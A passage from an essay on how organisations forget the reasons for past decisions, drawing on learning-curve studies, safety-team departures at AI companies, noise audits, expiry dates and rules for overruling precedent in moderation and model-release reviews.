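Here Kₜ is the stock of useful experience at the end of month t, qₜ is that month's output, and λ is the share of earlier experience that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. Researchers look for the value of λ that best fits the costs they observe.

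Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied this method to the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated λ at about 0.75. At that monthly rate, only 3% of a yard's experience at the start of a year would remain at the end (0.75¹²). Hiring and firing did not explain the loss.

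This result has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources in the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". The better data let him account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship takes longer to build it, which can look like forgetting.

Companies in other industries have lost some of what they learned from experience. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. Costs fell with experience, but the benefit faded rapidly. The stores belonged to ten franchisees, and knowledge spread only between stores with the same owner. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found strong evidence of forgetting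 at an aircraft manufacturer, where only part of the experience with one model helped the firm build another.

Researchers also disagree about how much depends on individual workers. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) studied ambulance companies and found that both staff turnover and the fading of unpractised skills mattered, but turnover had about twice the effect. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, by contrast, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) concluded that most of what a car plant had learned did not stay with its workers, although they had helped to discover it. A car plant can build a solution into a tool or procedure, but this may not be possible with a paramedic's judgment.

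These studies measure lost skill, which is only loosely related to lost reasons. A pizza store that forgets how to work efficiently has higher costs, so its owner may notice. Moderators who forget why a rule exists can apply it as fast as before, and their figures won't change until they meet a case the rule doesn't fit. The shipyard dispute still shows why anyone comparing a team's decisions across several years has to check whether the cases changed too.

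### Lessons from disasters

Accidents should be easier to remember than ordinary work. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, found that American coal mining companies learned from earlier disasters, including those at other companies' mines, how to prevent new ones. AI developers could likewise learn from one another's incidents if they published enough detail.

But the lessons may not last. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied serious errors in the pharmaceutical industry in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. They argue that a serious error turns a company's attention to safety, but that attention later returns to other goals and the lessons fade until another serious error revives them. NASA's history between the Challenger and Columbia accidents looks similar, though two accidents aren't enough to establish a cycle.

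Governments forget too. In *Explaining Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2019), the political scientist Alastair Stark used interviews with officials to trace the problem partly to staff turnover and repeated reorganisation. Interviews help explain how forgetting happens, but they can't measure how much an institution has forgotten, because officials can't list lessons that no one there remembers.

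### Departures from AI companies

OpenAI has closed or reorganised several teams since 2024. One was its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

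In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI remained at the company (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one man's estimate, and he had become a critic of the company. It also measures departures rather than lost knowledge. Some who stayed after the Superalignment team closed moved to teams where they could do similar work, so colleagues could still ask them why they had made a decision.

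The end of the Mission Alignment team probably matters less. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) treats the team as Superalignment's successor, but Platformer reported that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission, so its members may have known little about how OpenAI had assessed particular models.

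OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, helped to prepare the 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework and then moved to a healthcare project inside the company, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denies. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, with separate leaders for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. This split could preserve specialists' knowledge but leave fewer people who remember how the company weighed one kind of risk against another.

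David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 is a clearer example of an organisation losing its memory. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he presumably knew why a test had disappeared or a comparison had changed from one report to the next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that his three and a half years there made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company".

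Robinson left because he objected to OpenAI's method of releasing products, then looking for problems and improving the safeguards, not because of forgotten precedents. He thinks this method "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

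People who stay can also keep what they know to themselves. In the same month, three safety researchers said OpenAI had fired them for warning about the dangers of AI. OpenAI denied this and said an internal investigation had found a significant breach, according to CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers think their dismissal will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. The dismissals could have this effect whichever account of them is true.

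Anthropic has lost senior safety staff too. The head of its Safeguards Research team, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026 without giving a specific reason, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

The largest documented cuts to trust and safety came at Twitter, where Elon Musk dismissed nearly a third of the team after buying the company in October 2022. Blackwell cites research finding that the average proportion of hate speech on the site quadrupled in the following weeks. Forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause of this rise, because Musk also chose to reinstate more than 6,000 banned accounts. He openly rejected many of the old decisions, and even a full team with perfect records would have had to carry out his new policy.

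The public record shows who left the AI companies and, in some cases, where they went, but it doesn't show that any departure changed a later decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after all of these reorganisations, so it could still refuse a release. But a team can apply a threshold without knowing why an earlier team chose it. A company could check whether its staff still know the reasons by asking them to explain, say, twenty thresholds and comparing their answers with documents from the time. If neither the staff nor the documents give the reasons for a threshold, the company will know that it needs a fresh justification.

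### Writing down the reasons

The obvious remedy is to record the reason with the ruling. Ben's decision on the phone-scam post might have read: "Keep. The post warns readers, and newspapers have already printed the script. Reconsider if scammers start copying it from here." The next reviewer would then know, whether or not she agreed, which facts mattered and when the ruling might no longer apply.

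Evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. In the Knin cartoon case, Meta noticed its mistake only while preparing an explanation. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments. They thought more self-critically when they knew beforehand that they would answer to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. When they knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to shift towards that view. A reviewer who writes reasons for a manager with well-known opinions may therefore produce a neat argument for the manager's position. Neither finding shows whether a recorded reason helps people who read it years later.

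Writing reasons also takes time. If a moderator makes a thousand decisions in an eight-hour day, spending 15 seconds typing a reason for each would take more than four hours. A company can reasonably limit written reasons to rulings that will guide other decisions, such as those that go into the reviewers' notes, and to the few releases it reviews each year.

Lawyers may still object, because a candid note that the staff were divided can become evidence in a lawsuit. The families suing OpenAI, for example, would presumably want any such notes about the Tumbler Ridge account. A company that keeps no notes avoids this risk, but it also has less evidence to defend itself when someone accuses it of deciding for a bad reason.

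### Deciding old cases again

Recorded reasons don't show whether other people would have reached the same decision. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues developed a test for this called a noise audit. Several professionals separately judge the same cases, and the organisation measures how much their answers differ.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an audit at an insurance company. Underwriters, who set the price of insurance, read descriptions of the same customers and named a premium for each. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the average of the two premiums. If one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might ask for $16,700. The company could tell that such differences were costing it money without knowing the right premium, because it loses customers when it charges too much and loses money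 on them when it charges too little.

People also judge the same thing differently at different times. *Noise* cites a study in which software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average. So a reviewer who reverses one of her old rulings may have learned something, or her judgment may just vary from day to day.

A noise audit compares people at one point in time, so to detect drift a company also has to include old decisions. Suppose a platform rewrote its rule on scam scripts a year ago and now removes more posts. Managers assume the new rule is responsible. To check, they draw 200 rulings at random, 80 of them removals, from the year before the rewrite and hide the outcomes, the original reviewers' names and any notes.

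Each post then gets three new decisions from three different people, whom the managers assign at random. Two of them work separately from the old text of the rule, the one in force when the original reviewer decided. The third works from the current text. The results, in invented figures, might look like this:

| Comparison | Keep became remove | Remove became keep | Net change in removals |
|---|---|---|---|
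| One current reviewer and another, both using the old rule | 16 | 14 | +2 |
| Original ruling and a current reviewer using the old rule | 36 | 8 | +28 |
| A current reviewer using the old rule and one using the new rule | 27 | 11 | +16 |

The top row measures random disagreement. Two people applying the same rule in the same month disagree on 30 of the 200 posts, or 15%. The disagreements go in both directions about equally often, so they nearly cancel out.

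The middle row shows drift. The rule is the same on both sides of the comparison, but removals rise from 80 to 108. Of the 44 decisions that changed, 36 went from keep to remove and 8 went from remove to keep. If the standard had not moved, the two kinds of change would be equally likely, and the probability of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 40,000.

The bottom row shows the effect of the deliberate policy change alone. Time and staff are the same on both sides and only the text differs, and removals rise from 108 to 124. In all, 44 more posts come down than two years ago, but the rewrite accounts for only 16 of them. A manager who compared only the old outcomes with today's would have attributed all 44 to the rewrite.

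The method depends on which posts the managers choose. If they had re-examined only removals, every disagreement would have turned a removal into a keep, and the team would have seemed to grow more lenient. A sample of successful appeals would mislead them similarly. The mix of posts should also resemble the team's ordinary work, because the share of clear violations can affect how strictly people judge borderline cases, as Levari and colleagues found.

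Making current reviewers forget the new rule is harder. They have worked with it for a year and will probably read the old text somewhat more strictly as a result. The middle row would then count part of the deliberate change as drift. A company could reduce the problem by using people who haven't yet learned the new rule, or avoid it by running the exercise just before each rewrite. Reviewers may also lack something the original reviewer could see, such as a web page that no longer exists.

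The figures also don't show whether the drift was a mistake. The newer, stricter reading might be better because staff have learned how scammers operate. To find out, the company could show policy experts both decisions on each of the 44 changed posts, without saying which came first.

The exercise takes 600 decisions. At three minutes each, that is 30 hours of work, plus the time to prepare the files. This is little work for a large platform. A release committee would find it harder, because it has few past decisions and its members will recognise every model they approved.

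### Expiry dates

A company that reviews only a sample will miss most bad rulings. It could instead give each ruling an expiry date, so that somebody has to decide whether to renew it. If Facebook's emergency ban on face mask advertisements had had an expiry date, staff would have had a reason to switch off the automated blocking once the shortage was over.

Legislatures have tried sunset clauses, which end a law or agency on a set date unless legislators renew it, with mixed results. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976. More than thirty states followed, but some later gave up the practice, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. It extended them briefly as the date approached, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Legislators may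 have found the powers useful, but by then investigators also relied on them, which is a common form of lock-in.

The review workload depends on how many rulings a company keeps and how long each one lasts before it needs renewal. With 500 rulings that each last one year, staff must review about ten a week. If rulings last three years, staff review about three a week, but a bad ruling stays in place for longer. If staff have too many renewals, they will start approving them without reading them, and people may wrongly assume from the new date that the ruling was recently reviewed.

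Managers must also decide what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. An emergency restriction on users can lapse. A safeguard that stops an AI from helping with biological weapons should stay in force until someone has reviewed it. Otherwise, a reorganisation that leaves nobody in charge of renewals could remove it by accident.

### A fixed baseline

Judging each release against a fixed baseline partly serves the same purpose as re-deciding old cases, because it stops small increases in risk from compounding. The arithmetic is sound, but there is less practical experience with this approach. The FDA similarly offers the option of judging a device against agreed standards, but hardly any makers of AI devices used it in 2024.

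To keep the reference usable, a company has to preserve the old model, the test questions and the grading software, and retest the old model whenever it changes part of the test. Tests also stop being informative once every model passes them, and a test from 2024 may not cover what an agent can do in 2026.

A fixed baseline also gives whoever chose it a lasting influence over later decisions. If the original model was too dangerous, a rule that no later model may be more than 10% worse will keep allowing models that are just as dangerous. The committee therefore needs some way to judge the baseline itself, for example by estimating how much harm the original model did. When it replaces the baseline, it should assess at least one model against both the old and the new, so that any loosening of the standard is recognised as a decision.

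### When to overrule

When a review finds a doubtful ruling, the company has to decide whether to drop it. Dropping it whenever a new reviewer disagrees would be a mistake, because reviewers disagree so often. If reviewers are evenly split on a post, a single new reviewer will reverse the old ruling half the time, and the next reviewer may reverse it back.

Using more reviewers lets the company avoid most of the pointless reversals while losing few of the useful ones. Suppose five reviewers decide the post without seeing the old ruling, and the company overturns that ruling only if at least four of them disagree with it. If reviewers are evenly split on the post, the panel overturns the ruling 19% of the time, compared with 50% for a single reviewer. If 80% of reviewers would reject the ruling, the panel overturns it 74% of the time, compared with 80% for a single reviewer. The company needs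 five reviews instead of one.

Courts also use stated grounds to decide whether to overrule a precedent. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the US Supreme Court listed considerations that included the quality of the earlier decision's reasoning, whether its rule had proved workable, what had changed since, and how far people had relied on it. Such a list makes judges address the same points each time, but they can still reach different conclusions. After considering similar factors, the Court kept the central holding of *Roe v. Wade*, on abortion, in 1992 and overruled the decision in 2022.

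A company could overrule a decision on more factual grounds than a court can. For example, harm may have followed from posts it kept up, a noise audit may have found that reviewers can't apply the ruling consistently, or the product may have changed so that the original reason no longer applies. These grounds all require new information, which overruling lacks in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model. "We would decide this differently today" is a weaker ground. It may be enough for a ruling that nobody relies on, but otherwise the company should be able to say what it has learned.

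Decisions become less predictable when a company can easily overrule its past ones. If it drops 5% of its rulings each year, a user who learns the rules today can expect 77% of them to still apply in five years. If it drops 30% a year, only 17% will. Users then have less reason to learn the rules, and reviewers have less reason to consult old cases. A company under pressure can also discard a strict ruling as easily as a mistaken one, and a safety team may value a precedent because it is hard to remove before a launch.

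An organisation that can overrule its past decisions need not change them constantly. Britain's highest court treated its own past decisions as binding until 1966, when it announced that it would depart from them where this seemed right, but it then used the power sparingly. Judges have a professional commitment to stability that a technology company may lack, so the company might need a formal restraint, such as letting only the policy team overrule past decisions and requiring it to publish any change.

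Companies can also reduce the harm to people who relied on the old ruling. A court normally applies its new rule to the parties in front of it, even though they acted while the old one was in force, but a platform can announce a starting date and leave earlier posts alone, or remove them without penalising the users. This is harder to justify when the old ruling allowed something dangerous, since a delay gives people time to exploit it.

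Deleting a ruling from the notes won't remove what the company has built on it, such as the filter in the phone-scam example or the Opus 5 assessment that relied on Fable 5's risk rating. If each ruling had a list of the filters, tests and later decisions that depend on it, staff would know what else to re-examine. But somebody has to keep the list up to date from the beginning, when the ruling still looks correct and the work seems unnecessary.
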